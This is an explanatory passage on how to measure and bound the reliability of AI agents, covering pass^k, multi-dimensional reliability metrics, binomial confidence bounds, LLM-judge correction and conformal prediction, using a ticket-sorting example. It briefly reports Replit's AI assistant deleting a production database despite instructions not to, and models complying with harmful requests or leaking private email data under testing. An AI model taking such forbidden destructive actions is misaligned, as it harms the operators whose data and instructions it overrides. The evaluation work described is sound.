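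Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can try several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, for customer service, where every customer needs the first attempt to work. If a system succeeds in c of n runs on a task, they estimate pass^k as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, that gives 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%. Cubing gives too high an estimate on average, because an observed success rate above the true rate raises the cube by more than one equally far below lowers it.

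In τ-bench, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's policy. An attempt succeeds if the final database is right and the customer has received the necessary information. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the failures had always fallen on the same tasks. GPT-4o was between these two cases, solving some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

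More recent agents show the same mixture. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), tasks passed in 19.3% of single runs and in all five runs of 13.8% of five-run sequences. If every task had been equally likely to pass, the second figure would have been 0.03%. But of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time, and a benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as a success. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass^3 scores were one-third to one-half of pass@3 scores.

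The two measures can also show what an upgrade has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on business tasks. Single-attempt success rose in all five business settings. At five attempts, the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant, and at twenty it had almost vanished. The training seems mostly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. In banking support, average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops may be due to chance, but a company that upgraded because of the higher average could find that it now mishandles some tickets it used to handle well.

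### Errors with different costs

Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose endpoint C sorts 99% of tickets correctly but marks the other 1% as spam and deletes them. An error by A or B costs the company $1, because an employee has to move the ticket. A deleted ticket costs $500 on average, because some report stolen accounts. Errors then cost $5 per incoming ticket with C (1% × $500), fifty times the 10 cents with A or B (10% × $1), even though C is the most accurate.

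This calculation follows a standard formula for risk:

risk = probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues use the formula to score how safely AI agents avoid violations, which are breaches of rules the system must keep, such as never deleting a customer's ticket. They give each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and subtract the risk from 1. If every error by the three endpoints counts as a violation, A and B score 0.975 (1 − 0.1 × 0.25) and C scores 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1). C looks safest because the scale treats the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, while the company's costs differ by a factor of 500.

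Rabanser and colleagues warn about a case much like C. They write that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% should not get a high safety score. They therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, but their own formula still gives that agent 0.99. The separate harm score, which is 1 minus the average severity of violations, reveals the problem. It is 0.75 for A and B, and 0 for C. A buyer should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately, not only at their product.

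Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) for the product, but that paper defines risk more broadly, as a "set of triplets", each containing something that can happen, its likelihood and its consequences. Such a list would still show the deleted tickets. This matters particularly for agents because, as Pan and colleagues observe, most of their failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. For example, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. One such case can greatly change an average severity calculated from a handful of violations.

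### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure these properties together, in a study whose final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They surveyed fields such as aviation and nuclear power and found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), recognizes when it is likely to fail (predictability), and limits the damage when it does (safety).

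The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 of the questions in GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping the other 24 because of errors in the tasks or their answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, so most of the remaining variation came from the servers and from rounding in the calculations.

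They then had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also injected faults such as timeouts and error messages into tool calls with a probability of 20%, and in other runs they changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also acted as an LLM judge, searching the record of each run for violations and grading their severity.

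The table lists the twelve metrics and, for each, the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page. A score of 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
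| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | accuracy with changed formats / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
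| Robustness | Prompts | accuracy with paraphrases / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 or 0 | 0.43–0.84 |
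| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks with no violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity among tasks with a violation | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for predictability, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency. With five runs, the corrected formula gives a task 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. The old formula gave every split task 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. *New Paper*, the article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing the preprint, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, a range calculated with the old formula. The corrected scores are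 biased upward when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

### What improved and what barely did

Newer models estimate their overall success rate much better than older ones, which were often badly overconfident. They also break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Most agents cope well with faults and changed formats. Paraphrased instructions still cause trouble, more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because an agent that misreads a GAIA question can end up doing an entirely different web search.

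Consistency has hardly improved. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but perform them in a different order. The time and money they spend on the same task also vary, especially on GAIA.

Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, has also improved little. An agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scored 0.54 on discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. On the τ-bench tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to pick out their own failures. For the ticket company, a rule such as "send a ticket to a person if confidence is below 70%" may therefore catch few of the errors, and the company has to test the rule before relying on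 it.

### How separate reliability is from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy and conclude that reliability has lagged behind it. The tracker's figures support the claim of independence much better for some metrics than for others. Across the 15 agents, accuracy correlates at only 0.43 with outcome consistency but at 0.92 with the overall reliability score.

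One reason for the second figure is that the Brier score, which makes up a third of the overall score, depends directly on accuracy. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. The overall score also has a narrow range, from 0.69 to 0.87, because most agents are close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, so the flatter trend in the overall score is partly a result of how the score is calculated. The evidence that reliability is a separate property comes from the individual metrics, especially outcome consistency and discrimination.

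Outcome consistency can also mislead, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than the 0.71 scored by an agent with 71.1% accuracy. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning over patient records, separates cases where every attempt is right (pass^k) from cases where every attempt gives the same wrong verdict. A hospital would want to know both numbers, since agreement between runs might otherwise lead it to trust a verdict that is wrong every time.

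Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights in the overall score are a choice. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has an overall score of 0.80, the same as an agent with a consistency of 0.69, because it is more robust to changed conditions. An airline that wants to treat identical refund requests identically should not regard those two agents as equal, although varied answers are an advantage in a brainstorming tool. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids weights by keeping the metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. This seems better suited to deployment decisions, because a high robustness score cannot then make up for deleted tickets.

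### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as endpoints A and B do. Perfect accuracy would remove this difference, because a model that is always right is also consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tasks as models improve.

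How much this matters depends on the accuracy. At 90%, the chance of eight correct repeats ranges from 43%, if all tickets are equally risky, to 90%, if the same tickets always fail. At 99% accuracy the range is 92% to 99%, and at 99.9% it is 99.2% to 99.9%. So the objection is largely right about consistency once accuracy is very high, but it is much weaker about severity. If endpoint C improved from 99% to 99.9% and still deleted the tickets it got wrong, its errors would cost 50 cents per ticket, five times as much as those of A or B.

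Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They concede that extending the trend in their data in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. But they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before, which their experiments do not test.

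Stronger models have appeared since the study. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, includes GPT-6 Astra. On tasks labelled "stop", the model's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so whatever it got right once, it got right all three times. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached 0.111. Agents have therefore become consistent at some kinds of work but not others, and a single average over all the tasks would hide that.

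### Repeated tests without a guarantee

In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to build these ideas into AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The draft treated the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs and tests under changed conditions to be basic requirements, and they want reports to include worst outcomes as well as averages. They also warn that errors in answer keys distort predictability more than accuracy, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Their comment cites the 14-model preprint, but the case for repeated runs does not depend on the figures that were later corrected.

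If NIST adopted every recommendation, evaluators would learn much more about how a system fails, but they would still be measuring it on benchmark tasks. The study's 26 airline tasks are not a random sample of any airline's requests, and Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program per benchmark, so the same models might behave differently inside another company's software. They also warn against treating high reliability scores as enough reason to deploy a system.

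The ticket company could avoid the problem of unrepresentative tasks by running a random sample of its own tickets five times. It would learn whether its endpoint was more like A or B, and which tickets to send to a person. But a ticket that endpoint B sorts correctly only 90% of the time still has a 59% chance of five correct runs in a row (0.9⁵), so five correct runs do not show that the endpoint will always sort that ticket correctly. Similarly, a sample with no deleted tickets would not show that deletions never happen. Setting an upper limit on the deletion rate requires a confidence bound, which none of the twelve metrics provides.

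## Bounding the failure rate from a sample

The ticket company's endpoint missorted 60 of the 1,000 sampled tickets. Its true failure rate may be higher than 6%, and the company wants an upper limit on that rate before letting the endpoint run unattended. The company can calculate one if the tickets are independent draws from the deployment distribution and the configuration stays the same.

### The exact binomial bound

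If the endpoint fails on each ticket with probability p, the number of failures X among n independent tickets follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tickets from n. To set the limit, the company works out how surprising its result would be at different true failure rates. If the true rate were 7%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 60 failures or fewer about 12% of the time, so 7% is quite compatible with the result. At 8% the chance is only about 1%. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

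P(X = 0) + P(X = 1) + … + P(X = 60) = 0.05

The solution is p = 7.4%. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the endpoint sorts at least 92.6% of tickets correctly.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. It is called exact because its error rate never exceeds the stated one, however small the sample. If the true failure rate is 8%, the calculated limit is too low only when the sample contains 65 failures or fewer, which happens about 4% of the time. The same reasoning works for every other true rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The company only worries about failure rates that are too high, so it can allow the full 5% for the upper limit.

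A simpler bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. The chance that the observed failure rate falls short of the true rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 1,000 tickets, t is 3.9 percentage points, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.9% and the lower limit on accuracy is 90.1%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it holds for any score between 0 and 1 and does not use the fact that pass-or-fail results vary less when failures are rare. It is useful when a grader gives partial credit, such as 0.7 out of 1, which the binomial formula does not cover.

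### Samples without a failure

The company also worries about deleted tickets, which cost it $500 each on average. Suppose none of the 1,000 tickets was deleted. The binomial sum then has a single term, the chance of no deletions in n tickets, and the limit solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. (The two-sided version gives about 3.7/n.) For the company, the limit is 0.3%, or three deletions per 1,000 tickets. At $500 each, deletions could still cost $1.50 per ticket. An endpoint that missorts a tenth of its tickets at $1 each has ordinary errors costing 10 cents per ticket, a fifteenth as much. To lower the limit on deletion costs to 10 cents per ticket, the company would need about 15,000 tickets without a deletion.

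The table shows how many failure-free trials it takes to rule out a given failure rate at 95% confidence. The last column assumes the company receives 1,000 tickets a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, exact bound | Trials needed, Hoeffding | Time to receive the tickets, exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 | 7 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million | 3 days |
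| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million | 30 days |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8,200 years |

To rule out a failure rate of 1%, the company needs 299 trials if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two do. It also has to decide on the number of trials in advance. Suppose it tests 299 tickets, finds a failure, and keeps drawing new batches of 299 until one has no failures. An endpoint with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each time, but about a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts.

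Testers who want to check results as they arrive need a method designed for it. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that updates its confidence interval as testing proceeds and keeps the chance that any of the intervals is wrong below a set level. If scores are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the number of test questions has to grow roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error in the estimate, so halving the error takes about four times as many questions. The algorithm reduces the number needed by dividing questions into groups and drawing more from those where the results are most uncertain. In tests of GPT-4o on three benchmarks, it needed 20% to 40% fewer questions than the full benchmark. The guarantee assumes that the questions are independent draws from the task of interest.

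### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

The last row of the table is the subject of an old argument in software engineering. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, gives a well-known version. It considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. The system's mean time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone would pay to test more than ten copies.

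Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In earlier experiments on six programs, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli assumed that this trend would continue to the required level and calculated that the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Another possible shortcut is to have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version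 makes a failure by the other more likely. If a company had two different language models sort each ticket, both would likewise tend to fail on muddled complaints.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it even odds of running for another t. For this observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a one-half chance of failing within the next 1,000. An observer who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the program will run for a million hours essentially has to believe that before the test.

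The argument assumes that testers see only whether the program fails and know nothing about how it works, that the failure rate is constant, and that a test takes as long as real use. Butler and Finelli give an example in which the last assumption does not hold. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They did not think this helped with flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second.

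Running tests in parallel does help with language models, because a provider can run thousands of copies of an endpoint at once. Grading is then the harder part. If a member of staff needed 30 seconds to check each ticket, three billion tickets would take 25 million hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the tester now has to trust the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each result is right. An oracle that overlooks one failure in 1,000 may do little harm when the target is 1%, but when the target is one in a billion, even a tiny flaw in the test set-up can matter more than the sampling error.

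They deny having said, as other authors had reported, that nobody can demonstrate failure probabilities below one in 10,000 or 100,000. In their view, what a test can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. The ticket company does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. It needs 15,000 tickets to get the possible cost of deletions below 10 cents per ticket, and it receives that many in about two weeks.

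### Adding evidence from outside the test

The most direct reply to the argument is that testers usually know something about the system beforehand. Suppose the company's engineers add a filter that blocks every delete command the model issues. The filter is a few lines of ordinary code that they can inspect and verify, so before the first test they already have reason to expect very few deletions.

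Bayesian statistics combines such expectations with test results. It starts from a prior distribution, which says how probable each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the data. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution, and when the test has no failures, the details of the prior strongly affect the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks only for a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then searches all the priors consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n trials without failure, the probability that the failure rate is at most p is at least

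θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p is larger than ε. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses the goal has a failure rate barely above p, which makes it as hard as possible to detect.

Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that the endpoint deletes fewer than 0.1% of tickets, and the filter was designed to keep deletions to one in 100,000. If the company is 90% confident beforehand that the filter works as designed, it needs about 750 tickets without a deletion, a quarter of the 2,995 in the table. If it is only 10% confident, it needs about 5,200. The 95% in the exact binomial bound limits how often the method errs, while the Bayesian 95% is a probability about this particular endpoint and is only as reliable as the prior belief.

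The belief therefore needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose earlier products all met their goals. If an observer starts with no opinion about the developer and sees n successes in n projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects give a probability of 90%. But to know that eight earlier filters each kept deletions below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean tickets from each. The new filter would also have to be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity between programs. They conclude that combining evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aviation needs.

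Conservative Bayesian inference is subject to this limit. In the form used here, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the prior belief gives no reason to prefer any lower rate. The method can reduce the number of labels the ticket company needs by a few thousand, but 750 tickets still cannot provide evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion.

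### Driverless miles

Driving is the best-known application of these calculations. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

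The smaller figures follow from the rule of three. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet needs to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it does no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles their conservative method would require for the same claim. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. The method requires many more miles if deaths occur. For a slightly stricter claim and a record with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

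Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo, which develops driverless cars, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020. That is well short of even the 69 million. Suppose a later fleet of driverless taxis covers 300 million miles and has 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and a few of its cars drive into construction closures without hurting anyone.

Such a record would strongly support a claim about injury crashes, because they are common enough that chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference of 80% over 300 million miles. It would still be unclear how well the company had matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads.

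A claim about deaths would be much weaker. Even if no one had died in any crash involving the cars, the upper limit would be 1 death per 100 million miles, only slightly below the human rate of 1.09. Showing an 80% reduction in the death rate would take almost 1.4 billion miles without a death. If the cars were already carrying passengers during those miles, the record would not contradict Kalra and Paddock, who asked what a company could show before release.

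For construction closures, the relevant trials are encounters with closures rather than miles driven, and most of the 300 million miles would contain none. Ten closures handled correctly would show only that the failure rate per closure is below 26%. A car that drives into a work zone has plainly failed, but these incidents would not appear in the injury statistics because nobody was hurt.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a related loss of detail. Their example is a safety monitor that decides whether to allow a car's planned move. In a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A coarser log might record only that the monitor made four errors, so an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad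 show that even deliberately cautious calculations from such data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. The ticket company should likewise record what kind of error each of its 60 failures was.

Mileage from earlier software also counts for less. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts only tests of the same software version, much as Pan and colleagues do for AI systems. Zhao and colleagues allow older miles to count if the assessor has reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles required for its own claim. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% confident needs about 19 million miles from the new version, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, which is more than the original test required.

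### Certifiers for language models

Several research groups have applied the exact binomial bound to language models. They write a program that generates requests at random, then bound the model's success rate on requests from that program. The early certifiers each covered one property: whether answers change with a person's demographic group, whether a model answers questions about a text correctly, whether it stays safe over a long conversation, or whether an agent picks the right tool.

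*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such tests. The user describes possible situations as a graph, whose nodes might be products, faults and customers and whose links show which of them go together. The program makes prompts by inserting random parts of the graph into templates. It draws each prompt independently from the same distribution, sends it to the model and checks the response. The number of acceptable responses then gives a Clopper-Pearson interval. The method needs no access to the model's internals, which the developers of most leading models do not share.

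Chaudhary and colleagues tested a version of Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, on driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. It gave a safe response at most 10% of the time. On a set of adversarial prompts, a small language model, Qwen-3 (4B), had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, at 95% confidence. Both results are convincing evidence against the models because the failure rates are so high. A certificate of good performance would need more trials and a much better argument that the generated prompts resemble real ones.

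The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the distribution defined by the program. If the ticket company generated 3,000 tickets from a graph of its products and common faults, and the endpoint sorted every one correctly, the company could claim a failure rate below 0.1% on tickets from that generator. Real customers write about two problems at once and misspell the product's name. Unless the generator produces such tickets about as often as customers do, the failure rate on live traffic may be far higher than 0.1%.

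Generated tickets are more useful for rare situations. If one ticket in 200 reports a stolen account, the company's random sample has about five of them. Five correct answers would only show that the endpoint fails on fewer than 45% of such tickets. With 299 generated reports and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1%, but only for reports like the generated ones. The company could use this result to decide whether to collect a few hundred real reports.

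### Correcting for an LLM judge

People's time is the main cost of these tests, so many evaluators use an LLM judge to grade the answers. The judge makes mistakes too. Two numbers describe them: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. If the endpoint's real failure rate is r, the judge will on average flag

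FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r

of the answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation to turn a limit on real failures into a limit on flags.

Suppose the ticket company will accept a failure rate below 8%. It runs the judge on 1,000 staff-labelled tickets, and the judge flags 54 of the 60 failures (90%) and 47 of the 940 correct answers (5%). For an endpoint that fails on exactly 8% of tickets, the judge would therefore flag 90% × 8% + 5% × 92% = 11.8%. The company then runs the judge on 20,000 unlabelled tickets, and it flags 10.1% of them. This is above the 8% limit, but it corresponds to a real failure rate of 6%. Underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous. A judge that caught only half of the failures and flagged 1% of correct answers would flag only 5.9% of tickets for an endpoint that really fails on 10%.

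The company has only estimated the judge's error rates, so Feng and colleagues lower the cutoff to allow for the uncertainty. With a tolerance of α, a flagging rate of α′ at that tolerance and 95% confidence, the share of flags has to be below

α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

where n is the number of tickets that only the judge graded, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and correct answers in the labelled set. For the company, n is 20,000, n₁ is 60 and n₀ is 940, and the cutoff is 10.6%. Its 10.1% passes.

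But the judge has gained the company almost nothing. A flag rate of 10.6% corresponds to a failure rate of about 6.5%, and the exact binomial test on the 1,000 human labels alone also passes an endpoint with up to 65 failures. Nearly three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false positive rate, which more judging cannot improve, so even an unlimited number of judged tickets would raise the equivalent failure rate only to 6.6%. When failures are rare, most answers are correct, so the judge's false positive rate matters a great deal. If the judge flagged 1% of correct answers instead of 5%, the equivalent failure rate would rise to 7.1% with the same 20,000 tickets.

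Feng and colleagues give a general condition under which adding a judge improves on human labels alone, and their experiments with toxic-text classifiers and a small chat model broadly agree with it. They also compared their test with prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that uses the human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling its two error rates. Those methods usually detected acceptable models more often, but modelling the error rates lets a tester see what is wrong with the judge.

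*Noisy but Valid* claims in its abstract to control false certification in finite samples, but its theorem adds error terms that shrink only as the samples grow. The guarantee is therefore approximate, unlike the exact binomial bound. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be imprecise for rare failures. The method cannot be applied to deleted tickets, because a labelled set with no deletions gives no estimate of how many deletions the judge would catch.

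### Estimating very rare failures

Some failures are so rare that ordinary sampling hardly ever finds them. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day, its users will see about one harmful answer a day, but a tester who tries 10,000 requests will probably see none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one answer per request can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74.0% of them when 10,000 random answers were sampled for each.

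To estimate such probabilities with fewer runs, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimate = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here x is an output of the altered model, and h(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 if not. P(x) is the probability that the original model produces x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. Suppose the ticket endpoint deletes a certain ticket once in 10,000 runs and an altered copy deletes it once in ten. If every output that deletes the ticket is 1,000 times as likely from the copy, each deletion counts as 0.001. In 500 runs the copy deletes the ticket about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling, with 500 runs of the original model, would probably have found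 no deletions.

In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires the probabilities that both models give to each output, which a company cannot get from an endpoint that returns only text. Harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one request is a poor guide to the whole deployment distribution. Angell and colleagues therefore combine estimates for many requests to predict the average and the worst case among new requests.

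The result is still an estimate, not a bound. It is right on average, but if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces, most estimates will be too low, and the tester may see no sign of the error. The company therefore could not certify the number as an upper limit on deletions.

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a request. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying these along an answer gives the exact probability of that answer. If a search finds some harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities cannot exceed the total probability of harm, regardless of how the search found them or how many it missed. More searching can only raise the bound. The guarantee depends on the rule that decides what counts as harmful, which in several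 of the experiments was just a list of words.

These lower bounds can refute a claim that a model is safe, but they cannot certify that it is, because a low value may only mean that the search missed most of the harmful answers. The highest lower bound that Nazeri and colleagues found was a 1.3 in a million chance of a harmful answer to one request. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10%. The model would fail a standard that allowed one harmful answer in ten million to that request. Under a standard of one in 1,000, the tester would need many more samples to pass or fail it.

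## Guaranteed coverage and how conformal prediction obtains it

A confidence bound on a failure rate does not lower that rate. The upper limit for the ticket endpoint is 7.4%, so if the company can tolerate only 1%, it has to find a better model, keep people checking the tickets, or use conformal prediction. With conformal prediction, the company chooses the failure rate it can accept, and the endpoint returns a prediction set, here a list of candidate queues, instead of a single answer. The method makes the lists long enough that the chance of a list lacking a correct queue is at most the chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and other computer scientists developed the method around 2000, and its most common form, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002.

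### A prediction set by hand

The company first needs a score for every possible answer to a ticket, which should be high when the answer looks wrong. Suppose the endpoint assigns a probability to each of eight queues. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses 1 minus the probability as the score, so a queue with a probability of 0.97 scores 0.03. An endpoint that returns only text needs a different score. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents*, uses one that ranks answers by how often they come up when the same question is repeated.

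Let α be the acceptable failure rate, so that α = 0.1 means 90% coverage, and let n be the number of labelled tickets in the calibration set. The method has three steps:

1. For each calibration ticket, calculate the score of the right queue.
2. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
3. For each new ticket, return every queue that scores at or below the threshold.

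With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the sorted scores are

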